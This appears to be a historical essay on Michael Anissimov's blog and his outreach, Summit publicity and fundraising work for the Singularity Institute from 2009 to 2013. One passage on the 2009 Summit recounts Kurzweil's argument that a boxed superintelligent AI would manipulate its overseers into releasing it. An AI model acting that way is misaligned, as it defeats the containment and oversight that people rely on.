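# Accelerating Future and the Singularity Institute: Michael Anissimov's Blog as Outreach, 2009 to 2013

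## The Institute, the blog and the media director's job

Accelerating Future was a blog about transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing. Michael Anissimov, a science and technology writer, started it in 2006 under his own name. From early 2009 until January 2013 he was also media director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI safe. The job involved publicising the Institute's yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, as well as raising money, spreading announcements and answering critics. Anissimov already had readers when he took the job, and he kept the blog going while he held it.

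### What the Institute was for

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. On its early tax returns, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it rewrote the statement, keeping the aim of developing safe AI and adding the aim of fostering a research community around the subject, which made attracting people part of its official purpose.

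The Institute used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. In *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, Tyler Emerson (2004), then the executive director, listed several routes to it: artificial intelligence, direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and very detailed brain scans that a computer would then emulate. The Institute focused on AI mainly because it thought a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance AI than brain electronics, and because it guessed that AI would arrive first. If AI was going to produce the Singularity, anyone who wanted the Singularity to go well had to make sure the AI was safe.

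Friendly AI was the Institute's term for advanced AI that its designers had made reliably beneficial to people. The bulletin set out a policy that the Institute would not begin any project with a major potential for existential risk, that is, for wiping out humanity or ruining its future, until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. In May 2004 Emerson reported that the design for a "seed AI", a general intelligence able to improve itself, was nearly complete, but the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work.

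The Institute was very small for such a large plan. Its development team had two confirmed members, one of them Yudkowsky. The bulletin thanked nine donors for March and April 2004. Their one-time gifts came to $8,600, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans, and the monthly pledges totaled $280. The Institute was also looking for people to match $10,000 in donations so it could pay Yudkowsky what it called a subsistence salary. Volunteers met in an online chat room on Sunday evenings.

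By the time Anissimov became media director, the Institute had grown but was still small. Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong member with no connection to the Institute, reviewed its tax filings in *SIAI - An Examination* (2011) and called its budget and donor revenue "very small". Its offices that year were four apartments in downtown Berkeley.

### From volunteer to media director

Anissimov had been volunteering for the Institute for two years, since about 2002, when Emerson announced him as advocacy director on 7 April 2004. He was around 20 at the time.

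The May 2004 bulletin said he would represent the Institute at key conferences, do outreach to communities and individuals, and write pieces "conveying the Institute's mission to a wider audience". The list of duties does not mention the press, fundraising or a blog. Anissimov's entry ended with a link to his personal page on the Accelerating Future domain, while Emerson's, just above, linked to the "About" page on the Institute's website. The Institute was already sending its supporters to Anissimov's own site about two years before he started the blog.

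Timelines says the Institute hired him as media director in early 2009, but notes that it is unclear whether he had left after 2004 and come back or had simply changed positions. He does seem to have stayed close to the organisation, since a later biography credits him with helping to conceive the Summit in 2005, though he could have done that as an employee, a volunteer or a friend.

Emerson left in early 2009, and Michael Vassar, a long-standing supporter with a business background, announced himself as president in *Introducing Myself* (2009), posted on the Institute's blog on 16 February. Vassar had not yet gathered his earlier writing in one place, so for more of it he sent readers to an archive on Anissimov's website. As in 2004, the Institute was using Anissimov's personal site to supply something its own site lacked.

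Anissimov may have defined much of the media director's job himself. The best evidence is a farewell in *March Newsletter* (2013), in which Luke Muehlhauser, by then executive director, thanked him for applying himself "of his own accord" to tasks that needed doing. Muehlhauser's example was that Anissimov took up the Institute's public communications when he saw that nobody was handling them. Farewells tend to be generous, and Muehlhauser had not seen the post begin, having arrived only in April 2011, as an intern. Still, this would be odd praise for someone who had merely carried out a job description. If Muehlhauser was right, Anissimov had a fairly free hand, and a personal blog would have been a natural tool for him to use.

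Anissimov left in January 2013, after the Institute had sold the Summit and changed its communications strategy. On 30 January the Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name it still uses.

### The blog and its subjects

Anissimov's biographies date the blog to 2006, but he was already using its domain in 2004. On 22 March of that year, two weeks before his appointment, he sent *Re: Towards Human-level AI* (2004) from an Accelerating Future address to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects. In it he asked who was going to a Stanford lecture by the AI pioneer John McCarthy.

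Other projects grew up around the blog. LessWrong Wiki's *External resources*, a directory of outside sites, lists a second blog on the domain, by a writer it calls Tom, and an Accelerating Future People Database, which opened in September 2007 and offered over 100 pages on people developing new technologies. The directory describes Anissimov's blog as popular and gives its main subjects as "Transhumanism, AI, nanotechnology, and extinction risk." It lists the Institute's official blog separately.

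The futurist blog Sentient Developments (2009) gave a fuller account of his views when it introduced him on 29 May as a guest writer for June. According to its biography of him, Anissimov believed that humanity could rise or fall in the 21st century depending on how it handled AI, molecular nanotechnology and other powerful technologies. He largely agreed with Bill Joy's well-known warning about the dangers in the *Wired* essay "Why the future doesn't need us", but thought that "relinquishment", or giving up the dangerous technologies, was infeasible. He argued for speeding up the beneficial ones, especially intelligence enhancement and Friendly AI, so that people could use them to manage the risks of the rest.

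That is almost the same argument the Institute made. A reader who came to Accelerating Future to read about nanotechnology or life extension would have encountered the argument for Friendly AI as Anissimov's opinion, whether or not the Institute was involved in the post.

He was also doing some of a media director's work months before the Institute gave him the job. *Accelerating Future* (June 2008), a post on David Wood's own blog, recommended three of Anissimov's articles. One was a step-by-step reply to Richard Jones, who had written sceptically about molecular nanotechnology in a special report on the Singularity from the engineering body IEEE. Another gently criticised the more careless advocates of Singularity thinking. The third was an older, introductory list of technologies that might greatly enhance human life. Wood was an admirer choosing articles he liked, so the selection is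 favourable, but it shows Anissimov rebutting a critic and urging restraint on his own side.

Very little of this can be checked against the blog. LessWrong's *Michael Anissimov* entry gives the blog's old address, but attempts to open that address in late 2026 failed, and searches returned no page from the domain. Only what other sites quoted, copied or described can still be read. Posts on the Institute's separate blog survive.

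Second-hand records of the blog are imperfect because admirers and opponents both quote selectively, and posts could change after they were quoted. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, quoted a post in which Anissimov reported that malware still infested his blog's server and briefly disparaged the journal. By that writer's account, Anissimov then edited the post several times without saying so, removed the remark about the journal, and finally deleted the post. The passage can still be read only because an opponent quoted it, and the quotation preserves just one of several versions.

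### How many people read it

Three audience figures survive, all from biographical notes. According to the May 2009 note on Sentient Developments, the blog had received over 5 million visits since its founding. Thirteen months later, an interviewer called Socrates (2010) put the total at over 6 million in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*. A later biography instead gave a monthly figure of over 100,000 unique visitors.

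Taken at face value, the first two figures give a monthly rate:

(6,000,000 − 5,000,000) ÷ 13 ≈ 77,000 visits a month

The word "over" makes the growth rate uncertain. If the writers rounded down to the nearest million, "over 5 million" could mean anything from 5 million to just short of 6 million, and "over six million" anything from 6 million to just short of 7 million. The true increase could have been almost nothing or almost 2 million, which allows any rate from close to zero up to about 150,000 a month. The dates are uncertain too, because the two notes share much of their wording, and a stock biography can circulate for months before anyone updates the number in it.

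Averaging over a longer period gives a steadier estimate. The blog began in 2006, so by the end of May 2009 it had run for between 29 and 41 months. Five million visits over that period averages between 120,000 and 170,000 a month. A monthly figure of 77,000 would therefore mean that traffic had fallen by a third or more around the time he became media director. The totals are too coarsely rounded to tell whether it did, since 5.1 million in 2009 followed by 6.9 million in 2010 would show no fall.

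A unique visitor is counted once a month, however many visits he or she makes, so a month with 100,000 unique visitors must have had at least 100,000 visits. That minimum is above the face-value rate but well within the range that rounding allows. About 100,000 visits a month is a fair reading of all three numbers.

Regular readers must have been fewer. The same biographies report that his posts had reached the front pages of Digg and Reddit, two sites where users vote links up or down, and that a cable television show, *Attack of the Show*, had featured the blog. Such attention brings many visitors for a day or two, most of whom read one page and never return, and a cumulative total includes them all. The biographies were also promotional, and their figures presumably came from Anissimov himself, with no independent count to support them.

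### What else the Institute had in 2009

Even on a cautious reading, this was a useful audience for an organisation with few other ways of reaching the public. The Institute had run its own blog since 2007, and the oldest surviving post, Yudkowsky's "The Power of Intelligence", dates from 10 July of that year. Anissimov also wrote for the blog. On 12 December 2009 he used it to announce The Uncertain Future, a website that let visitors build their own forecasts of how technology would change civilisation.

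Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog on rationality, in February 2009. In its review of that year, which Timelines quotes, the Institute called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many participants in its Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered it through the site. The Institute opened a Twitter account on 13 August 2009, and its Facebook page had no posts until December 2010.

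The Institute also put out press releases. One for the 2009 Summit went through the distribution service PRWEB on 17 July, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2009), a nonprofit for which Anissimov also raised funds, carried a copy on its blog. A July release on the Summit's own website, from the Singularity Institute (2009), listed Vassar's name and telephone number for journalists, not the media director's. The president may have taken press calls himself because the office was so small, but this is another sign that the media director's title did not come with a fixed set of tasks.

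Each of these channels had a limit that a personal blog did not. A press release can announce a conference but does not allow an extended exchange with critics. The Institute's blog was an official publication, and its most likely readers were people who already knew of the Institute. LessWrong drew people interested in reasoning, and when Anissimov took up his post it was either weeks old or did not yet exist. Accelerating Future had been running for more than two years by then and had attracted readers interested in nanotechnology and life extension as well as AI. The blog's advantage over the official channels was probably greatest in his first months in the job, before LessWrong had built a following.

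## Filling and publicising the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summit was a weekend of talks by about 25 speakers on subjects such as AI, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. The Institute held the first one at Stanford University in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's archive page for the event. The Summit stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2008, then alternated between New York and the Bay Area until 2012. It usually drew more than 800 people, according to the archive page.

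The New York Summit of 3 and 4 October 2009 was the first outside California and the first with Anissimov as media director. The Institute announced the speakers about eleven weeks before the event. In that time it had to sell the tickets and interest reporters and bloggers, and afterwards put the talks online.

### Announcing the speakers

On 15 July KurzweilAI, the news site of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, published *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), which listed more than twenty speakers and noted that the Institute planned to announce them the next day. Vassar told the site that moving to New York would open the Summit to the East Coast and to Europe. The Institute's own release, *The Singularity Summit. Thinking About Thinking* (2009), is dated 16 July. On 17 July Thomas McCabe (2009) sent the PRWEB version to the SL4 mailing list,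 minutes after posting it on the Lifeboat Foundation's blog.

McCabe was evidently the Tom who kept the second blog on the Accelerating Future domain, since his email signature linked to it. That is the closest known connection between the domain and the July announcement. Anissimov very likely announced the speakers on his own blog too, since publicising the Summit was his job, but no such post is still online. If he did, many of his readers had probably already heard, because people who followed SL4, KurzweilAI or the Lifeboat Foundation were interested in much the same subjects.

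The economist Robin Hanson, one of the speakers, was uneasy about the list. Before the event he wrote *Singularity PR Dupes?* on the blog Overcoming Bias, noting that most of the distinguished speakers would stick to their usual topics. He wrote that only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Institute's Anna Salamon would directly address the controversial claims, and that all three would argue in favour. Hanson suspected the organisers of hoping to gain credibility from well-known people who had never endorsed those claims. A commenter replied that raising the field's status was a reasonable aim and would help Hanson's own career.

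Hanson was partly wrong about the programme. The blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) reproduced a report by the magazine writer Ronald Bailey, which described the philosopher David Chalmers addressing the Institute's central problem. Chalmers suggested running a self-improving AI inside a leak-proof computing environment and letting it out only if it proved to be nice. Kurzweil objected that people would have to look inside to check, and that a much smarter AI would notice them and manipulate them into releasing it.

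### Selling the tickets

A weekend ticket cost $498, as Courtney Boyd Myers (2009) reported for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence*. Registering by 20 August earned a 20% discount, which would have lowered the price to about $398 if $498 was the full rate. Yudkowsky's (2009) LessWrong post *Singularity Summit 2009 (quick post)* also listed discounts for students, for referrals and for mentioning the Summit on a blog. One commenter understood the blog offer as $50 off for displaying the Summit's banner, and asked whether he qualified, since his blog's readers were his mother and maybe a few others.

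Vassar made a more generous offer to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. By 11 September, Aaronson (2009) was telling readers in *The Singularity* that they could get half off the registration fee by mentioning his blog. He could not attend, and he teased the Summit's believers while admitting a soft spot for them. The Summit's name also caused confusion. One commenter complained about the $25,000 courses at Singularity University, and another had to explain that it was a separate organisation. The two were easy to confuse because Kurzweil had co-founded the university and was also the Summit's biggest attraction.

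Other groups passed the invitation on without any known discount. The Mormon Transhumanist Association posted *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) on 13 September, giving its members the dates and telling them they could register online.

David Wood's ticket is the only 2009 purchase with a known link to a blog post. Wood had recommended three of Anissimov's articles the year before, so he was the kind of reader Accelerating Future might have persuaded. He had also attended the 2008 Summit. In *Registering for the Singularity*, posted on 20 August, the last day of the early price, Wood (2009) wrote that work and family commitments had made him hesitate. He then quoted at length from a half-joking post by another blogger, Roko Mijic, titled "Save the world by going to the Singularity Summit". Mijic argued that smarter-than-human intelligence put the whole future at risk and that the Summits were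 the best way to get the message out. He thought each extra attendee added to their prestige and so sped up work on the problem. Wood registered that day. His post does not mention Anissimov, though he could easily have read about the Summit on Accelerating Future too.

LessWrong could offer Summit attendees the company of other readers, which a one-man blog could not easily match. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Salamon promised a large meetup of the site's readers during the weekend and suggested that people short of money could share hotel rooms and cars. The science blogger Razib Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, wrote that he went mostly to socialise, and judged from the number of people always lounging around the coffee room that many others did too.

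### Getting the event covered

The Summit's website had a page for press passes, and reporters and bloggers attended. Myers counted more than 800 attendees and Bailey about 900. Myers met two London hedge fund managers who had flown in because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. She also quoted a Berkeley doctoral student who did not attend the Summit. He said that nobody he worked with ever mentioned the subject.

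Some of the closest coverage came from critics. The New Atlantis (2009) sent Ari Schulman to write about the talks as they happened. After the first day, the journal's blog called most of them "rather dry and technical" and complained that they were too short for more than an overview, yet many speakers went into more detail than an audience could absorb. Khan, who reviewed the programme talk by talk, reported that Itamar Arel expected human-level AI within perhaps ten years, and that most of the audience disagreed when Arel asked for a show of hands.

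Khan, a blogger on Discover magazine's site, linked at the foot of his review to three responses, on Accelerating Future, LessWrong and a blog called Built on Facts. Anissimov's response is no longer online, so its argument is unknown. The link shows that he used his blog to continue the conversation about the Summit after it ended, and that Khan directed readers there.

Vassar was the spokesman in press coverage. KurzweilAI's story quoted him, and he told Myers that people living after the Singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. As media director, Anissimov may have helped arrange this coverage, since press officers often set up interviews for more senior colleagues. According to the biography that Socrates published in 2010, he also spoke informally, for the Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation, with reporters at The New York Times, New Scientist, the Financial Times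 and The Guardian.

A later biography on the website World Transformed lists coverage of the Institute in GQ, Popular Science, Scientific American, Time and other outlets "under Anissimov's tenure". The phrase dates the articles but doesn't show whether he had anything to do with them.

Both men gave an interview to Stephen Euin Cobb's podcast after the event. In *October 21, 2009 Episode*, Cobb (2009) introduced them as organisers of the Summit, but in his notes he described Vassar as "responsible for the organization" and did not call Anissimov media director. Cobb may have used an old biography, since his notes credit Accelerating Future with over 4 million visits, fewer than another biography had claimed that May.

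### Publishing the talks

The Institute had been slow to release the 2008 talks. Dharmendra Modha (2009) announced in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008* on 13 February 2009 that they were online, more than three months after the event. The top-rated comment under Yudkowsky's August post asked for the next set to appear promptly, and a reply asked for good audio as well.

Another commenter, Aleksei Riikonen, argued that the Summit's main purpose was outreach to intelligent people outside the community, such as chief executives who had never thought about the subject. He regarded webcasts and quick videos as luxuries for insiders, and worried that constant filming would make newcomers in the audience uncomfortable. Kaj Sotala replied that the famous speakers might attract a separate audience to a webcast, and that it would help strengthen people's ties to the community.

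The 2009 talks came out much faster. By 10 November, five weeks after the Summit, most were available, and The New Atlantis was recommending its favourites, including those by Chalmers and Peter Thiel. The videos were on a Vimeo channel in Anissimov's own name, so he was using a personal account for the Institute's work. No other part of the 2009 campaign carried his name so clearly, although the channel was separate from the blog.

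### The Summits of 2010 to 2012

The Institute issued its release for the San Francisco Summit of 14 and 15 August 2010 on 2 June. The academic Andy Miah (2010) copied it onto his site in *The Singularity Summit*. The LessWrong version, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), came with a call for someone to organise another meetup. *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) urged readers of Sentient Developments, where Anissimov had been a guest writer the year before, to register soon.

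Tickets now rose in price as the date approached. *Singularity Summit 2010 in San Francisco to Explore Intelligence Augmentation* (McCabe, 2010) listed them at $485 until midnight on 1 July, $585 until the end of that month and $685 after that. Students got $100 off, and anyone could get $100 off for each full-price attendee they referred, so a student who brought in four people by the first deadline could attend free. McCabe also told buyers that their tickets counted as tax-deductible donations to the Institute.

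Anissimov discussed the coming Summit in a podcast interview with Socrates, which went up on 30 June, the day before sales of the cheapest tickets ended. Three weeks later Anissimov (2010) added the event to Upcoming, a public events calendar. He opened the listing by claiming that the Summit "gathers the smartest people around to explore the biggest ideas of our time". McCabe had made a similar promise about the attendees, and Khan's remark about the coffee room suggests they had chosen a good selling point.

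The 2010 Summit took place in a ballroom with 1,100 seats, but the actual attendance is unclear. For the New York Summit of 15 and 16 October 2011, the Institute reported more than 900 attendees. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) had advertised it in June, and Wood signed up again in July. This time Wood (2011), in *Towards a mind-stretching weekend in New York*, gave the 2008 and 2009 talks as his reason, so he needed little publicity beyond the date. By then the videos were also on a more official-looking channel called SingularitySummits, which is credited in a republished recording of David Brin's talk, *So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody?* (2013).

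The Institute started publicising the last Summit earlier. It was held in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October 2012, and 33rd Square's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) relayed the names of confirmed speakers on 17 January, nine months ahead. Transcripts of the talks also became more complete. MIRI's page lists 31 recordings for 2009, only five of them with transcripts, and 17 for 2012, all with transcripts except the opening remarks. The Institute sold the Summit in December 2012.

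### Who founded and ran the Summits

According to the World Transformed biography, Anissimov "co-created the concept" of the Summit in 2005, at age 21. No other account of the founding includes him. According to MIRI's page, the Institute founded the Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel in 2006. 33rd Square names only Kurzweil and Thiel, and some accounts add Yudkowsky.

These statements can all be true. Anissimov was close enough to the Institute in 2004 to have suggested a conference a year before better-known people put their names and money behind it. The Institute also had an obvious reason to put Kurzweil and Thiel first, since their names impressed people. But the claim that Anissimov suggested the Summit rests on one of his promotional biographies, which is better evidence that he took part in early conversations than that the idea was his.

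The early Summits seem to have been Emerson's responsibility. According to MIRI's list, he introduced the 2006 event with Thiel and the Stanford lecturer Todd Davies, and welcomed the audience in 2007. Modha, who spoke in 2008, credited that year's Summit to a team, most notably Emerson, Susan Fonseca-Klein, Bruce Klein and Jonas Lamis. Anissimov may have been a less prominent member, but there is no evidence that he was.

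His role from 2009 onward is easier to believe. According to LessWrong's entry on him, he "co-organized the Singularity Summit from 2009 to 2012". He almost certainly wrote that himself, because the entry's revision history shows that a user named Michael_Anissimov added 202 characters, exactly the length of the original two-sentence text containing the claim. Cobb's podcast supports the claim for 2009, though Vassar was in charge. For 2010, the interview and the calendar listing show him promoting the event, which is a narrower job than organising it. The claim is plausible for a media director in 2011 and 2012, but his own word is the only evidence for those years.

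### Whether the blog sold tickets

Accelerating Future probably sold some tickets, but there is no way to tell how many. If 100,000 people read it in a month, roughly the figure in Anissimov's biographies, and one in a thousand bought a ticket, that would be 100 people, an eighth of an audience of 800. At one in ten thousand, it would be ten. Either rate is plausible, since a ticket cost about $500 and many readers would have had to fly to the event.

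The Institute may once have known how many people Anissimov's blog brought to the Summit. Aaronson's readers had to mention his blog to get their discount, so whoever handled registrations could have counted them, and a similar offer on Accelerating Future would have allowed the same count. The Institute does not appear to have published any such figures. Even a complete count of buyers who had read about the Summit on Anissimov's blog would overstate the blog's effect. Some of them would have gone to New York anyway, and in 2009 a regular reader of transhumanist sites could also have learned of the event from KurzweilAI, LessWrong, SL4 or the Lifeboat Foundation's blog.

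## Raising money and spreading announcements

Ticket sales for the Summit did little to pay for the Institute's other work. The event was free until 2008 and first made a surplus in 2010, according to Brandon Reinhart's review of the tax filings, *SIAI*. In February 2011 Institute staff discussed the Institute's finances with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. Karnofsky noted that the Summit was slightly profitable and that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year. About $250,000 of that came from Peter Thiel. The Institute needed other donors for most of the rest, and it approached them mainly through matching challenges.

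### The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge

In a matching challenge, large donors promise to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give before a deadline, up to a cap. The offer encourages people who might have given eventually to give now, and the charity's publicist gets a target and a date to write about.

The Institute had run matching challenges before, and by 2007 it was already relying on other people's blogs to reach donors. Timelines lists a $100,000 challenge that Thiel matched in the winter of 2005 to 2006. He backed a $400,000 challenge in May 2007, and someone called Tyler, presumably Emerson, sent the news to the popular blog Boing Boing, which published it as *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007).

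The 2010 challenge began on 23 December 2009. According to MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik put up $100,000 to match gifts until 28 February. If other donors gave the full $100,000, the Institute would have $200,000 for its work in 2010. Donors could give to the general fund or choose from a list of grant proposals, many of them for academic papers. Once a proposal was fully funded, the Institute publicly committed to the project.

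Most donors let the Institute decide how to use their money. When the total reached $100,000, $78,455 was in the general fund and the rest, about a fifth, was for particular proposals. One of the Institute's researchers later wrote that donors had specifically funded only two papers. The researcher also admitted that the Institute had underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to make progress on the papers, and that its plans for reporting back to donors had "failed badly". An outside author took on a paper about philanthropy and AI risk but never delivered it.

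### Anissimov's appeal

In the last week of February, Anissimov posted an appeal on the Institute blog. Donors were $11,840 short of the goal, and he told readers that Sunday the 28th was their final chance to have a gift matched. The sums at that point were:

$100,000 − $11,840 = $88,160 already given

2 × $88,160 = $176,320 secured, including the match

2 × $11,840 = $23,680 still available

Donors reached the target that Sunday, and the Institute thanked them the next day in MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010). The first $88,160 arrived over about nine weeks, at roughly $1,400 a day. The last $11,840 took a week at most, which is at least about $1,700 a day. Some of that increase probably had nothing to do with Anissimov, because people often wait until the deadline to donate.

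The responses on LessWrong are better evidence that the appeal worked. Someone copied its opening paragraphs there, credited them to Anissimov and linked to the rest on the Institute blog. About two dozen readers replied that they had given between $5 and $2,000, and more than half of them had given $100 or less. At the exchange rates of the time, the gifts add up to roughly $8,000, though some readers included money they had given earlier in the campaign. Another commenter kept a running count of donations since the post, which had reached 45 donors and $4,500 at the last update.

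Some of these people clearly gave because of the post. One thanked the poster for the link and donated $15, and another gave just before the deadline "courtesy of a helpful reminder". Others had decided to give much earlier, including a reader in Russia who had spent almost two months moving $1,450 out of an online payment service whose daily limit kept changing.

Donors also encouraged one another in the comments. A reader who had cut back on personal spending to give $500 hoped that announcing it would nudge a few others. Yudkowsky told someone who was giving 22.5% of a year's gross income that he wished he could upvote the comment twice. Salamon said that a cheque would count from the day the donor mailed it, and that the backers would also match contributions from employers. When a student asked whether to pay off college loans first, another member consulted Vassar and reported that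 the Institute needed money soon enough to justify giving now.

### Which page Razib Khan copied

Khan passed the appeal on to his Discover readers on the final day. In *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, he quoted the paragraph with the $11,840 figure and added that about a third of his readers were sympathetic to transhumanism.

He could have found the text on either blog, since he had linked to Accelerating Future after the 2009 Summit. But the paragraph matches, word for word, the one that LessWrong took from the Institute blog, so the Institute blog is the likelier source. Khan also kept a copy in his own archive, with the original headline but without naming a source. Anissimov had good reason to post the appeal on Accelerating Future as well, probably in the same words, but no copy from that blog has turned up.

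The launch announcement is harder to trace. An earlier post under the same title, Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, quoted the Institute as saying it had put more details of its work online than ever before. The quoted sentence is missing from the version of the announcement on MIRI's site. The Institute may have edited its post later, or Discover may have quoted a different version, perhaps from an email or Anissimov's blog.

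### Why the Institute needed small donors

Small gifts also helped the Institute keep its tax status. To remain a public charity, it had to pass the public support test, a US tax rule meant to ensure that a charity draws on a broad range of donors. The current version, in the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990) (2025)* (2025), requires at least a third of a charity's support over a five-year period to come from the general public, government bodies or other public charities. A charity with a share between 10% and a third can still qualify if it shows public backing in other ways, for instance by continually seeking donations from the public. A charity that meets neither standard, and does not qualify as a public charity on other grounds, becomes a private foundation.

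The rule limits how much a single rich donor can help. A person's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Anything above that still counts towards the total, so it lowers the public share. In the IRS example, 2% of the total is $12,000, so a foundation that gives $80,000 adds $12,000 to public support and $80,000 to the total.

The figures the Institute gave Karnofsky can serve for a simplified version. Suppose it took in $600,000, all of it in donations, and Thiel was the only donor above the limit. Using one year instead of five:

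Limit per donor: 2% × $600,000 = $12,000

Public support: $350,000 from others + $12,000 from Thiel = $362,000

Public share: $362,000 ÷ $600,000 ≈ 60%

That would be an easy pass. With an income of $500,000 the share would be 52%, and with $700,000 it would be 66%. But Thiel was not the Institute's only large donor. Suppose that five other people had given $50,000 each, leaving $100,000 from small donors:

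Public support: $100,000 + (6 × $12,000) = $172,000

Public share: $172,000 ÷ $600,000 ≈ 29%

The Institute would now be below a third. The five extra donors are hypothetical, but the Institute did rely on a few people. In 2007, Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell gave $323,000 between them. The actual calculation would also leave out Summit ticket sales, because charities report admission fees separately.

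The Institute explained the rule to its supporters and warned that it was "running short on public support". Its explanation used the older four-year period. Regulators had proposed changing this to five years, and the Federal Register (2011) published the final regulations that September.

For every extra dollar from a small donor, a charity exactly on the one-third line can accept two more from donors already over their limit and stay on the line. In a matching challenge, large donors add only one dollar for each dollar that others give. As long as those others were small donors, a successful challenge improved the Institute's position on the test while doubling the money.

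### The later challenges and the donor list

The Institute ran two more challenges over the next eighteen months, each capped at $125,000. Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, backed the first, according to MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010). It opened on 21 December 2010, and MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) announced on 20 January that donors had met it. About twenty backers supported the summer 2011 challenge, which reached its target near midnight on 29 August, two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). Across all three challenges, donors gave $350,000, which the backers matched in full.

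It is unclear how much of the backers' half depended on other people's donations. When LessWrong discussed the summer challenge, one reader asked what the backers would do with their money if nobody else gave. A backer with $1,100 to spare replied that if donors reached only 80% of the target, the Institute would get 80% of that $1,100 and the rest would pay for a party, though the plan was "totally non-binding". Other backers may have intended to give the full amount regardless. In that case the challenge could still have prompted people to donate, but their gifts would not have increased what the backers gave.

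In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser estimated that Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* brought in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money raised that summer. If he meant only the donors' half, that was about $25,000 to $31,000. No comparable estimate exists for Accelerating Future.

A subscriber to the Singularity Institute's email updates reposted its *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) on a personal blog. The footer identifies the feed as "The Singularity Institute Blog", so the copy did not come from Accelerating Future, but the sender's address was Anissimov's personal Gmail account. As with the Summit videos, he was running an official channel through his own account.

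The same email advertised a credit card that would pay the Institute $50 after the first purchase and 1% of most later spending. At 1%, cardholders would have had to spend almost $1.2 million to raise the $11,840 that Anissimov had asked for in 2010.

Anissimov also handled donor records. After the winter challenge, the Institute said it was preparing a public page where donors could give their names and their reasons for donating. That spring, in the LessWrong discussion of Reinhart's findings, a commenter linked to a list of people who had given at least $1,000 over the past few years and asked anyone missing from it to write to Anissimov's Institute address. Anissimov therefore almost certainly compiled the list. He had gone through thousands of PayPal records and picked out the donations by eye, because Summit payments were mixed in with them. Two tickets at the 2010 price of $585, for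 instance, came to $1,170, which could easily be mistaken for a large donation.

This was tedious work for a media director, and Anissimov may not have been full-time. Karnofsky's rough notes of what staff told him that February list salaries only for Yudkowsky, Vassar, Salamon and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, but he may have left out Anissimov's.

### Announcing Tegmark and Muehlhauser

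On 3 March 2010, three days after the challenge closed, the Institute announced on its blog that the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark had joined its advisory board. The announcement's date and location come from a link that Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor, posted eleven days later in *everything-list and the Singularity* (Dai, 2010). Dai was writing to a mailing list that discussed the idea that all possible universes exist. Tegmark's work had helped inspire the list, so his appointment gave Dai a reason to introduce its members to the Singularity and LessWrong.

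Dai did not say where he first heard the news or who wrote the announcement. Anissimov may have written it and may have repeated it on Accelerating Future, but the Institute blog is the only place it is known to have appeared.

Anissimov certainly took part in the other announcement. When the Institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher in September 2011, Anissimov interviewed him in writing, asking thirty questions about his background, the Institute's mission, its research and the value of training people in rationality. Muehlhauser mentioned the interview a few months later without saying where it had appeared. It is more likely to have appeared on the Institute blog, since it introduced a new employee and explained the research programme, but Anissimov could have published it on his own blog or on both.

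Muehlhauser used the interview again after he became executive director that November. Someone asked him what the Institute would give a mathematician as capable as Terence Tao to work on, and he quoted the list of open problems he had given Anissimov. One was how an AI could make the best decisions when it could rewrite its own code, including the part that made the decisions. Another was how it could keep the same goals while its understanding of the world changed.

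### The theft of 2009

The Institute was quieter about bad news. According to Timelines, Willey, then an intern, discovered in November 2009 that someone had been stealing from the Institute. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, which was about 19% of its 2009 gross receipts of $631,794 and more than other donors would give in the whole 2010 challenge. The tax filing attributes the theft to a contractor, while Timelines elsewhere attributes it to two former employees.

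Vassar told donors about the theft by email in December. A LessWrong member who later described the email was unsure whether newsletter subscribers had also received it. Vassar wrote that the Institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust, that pending legal action limited what he could say, and that people could contact him with questions. An early police report had put the loss at $51,000, less than half the final figure. In spring 2011, when Reinhart's review made more LessWrong readers aware of the theft, a member familiar with the case said that the Institute had recovered little of the money and that its financial controls had been inadequate.

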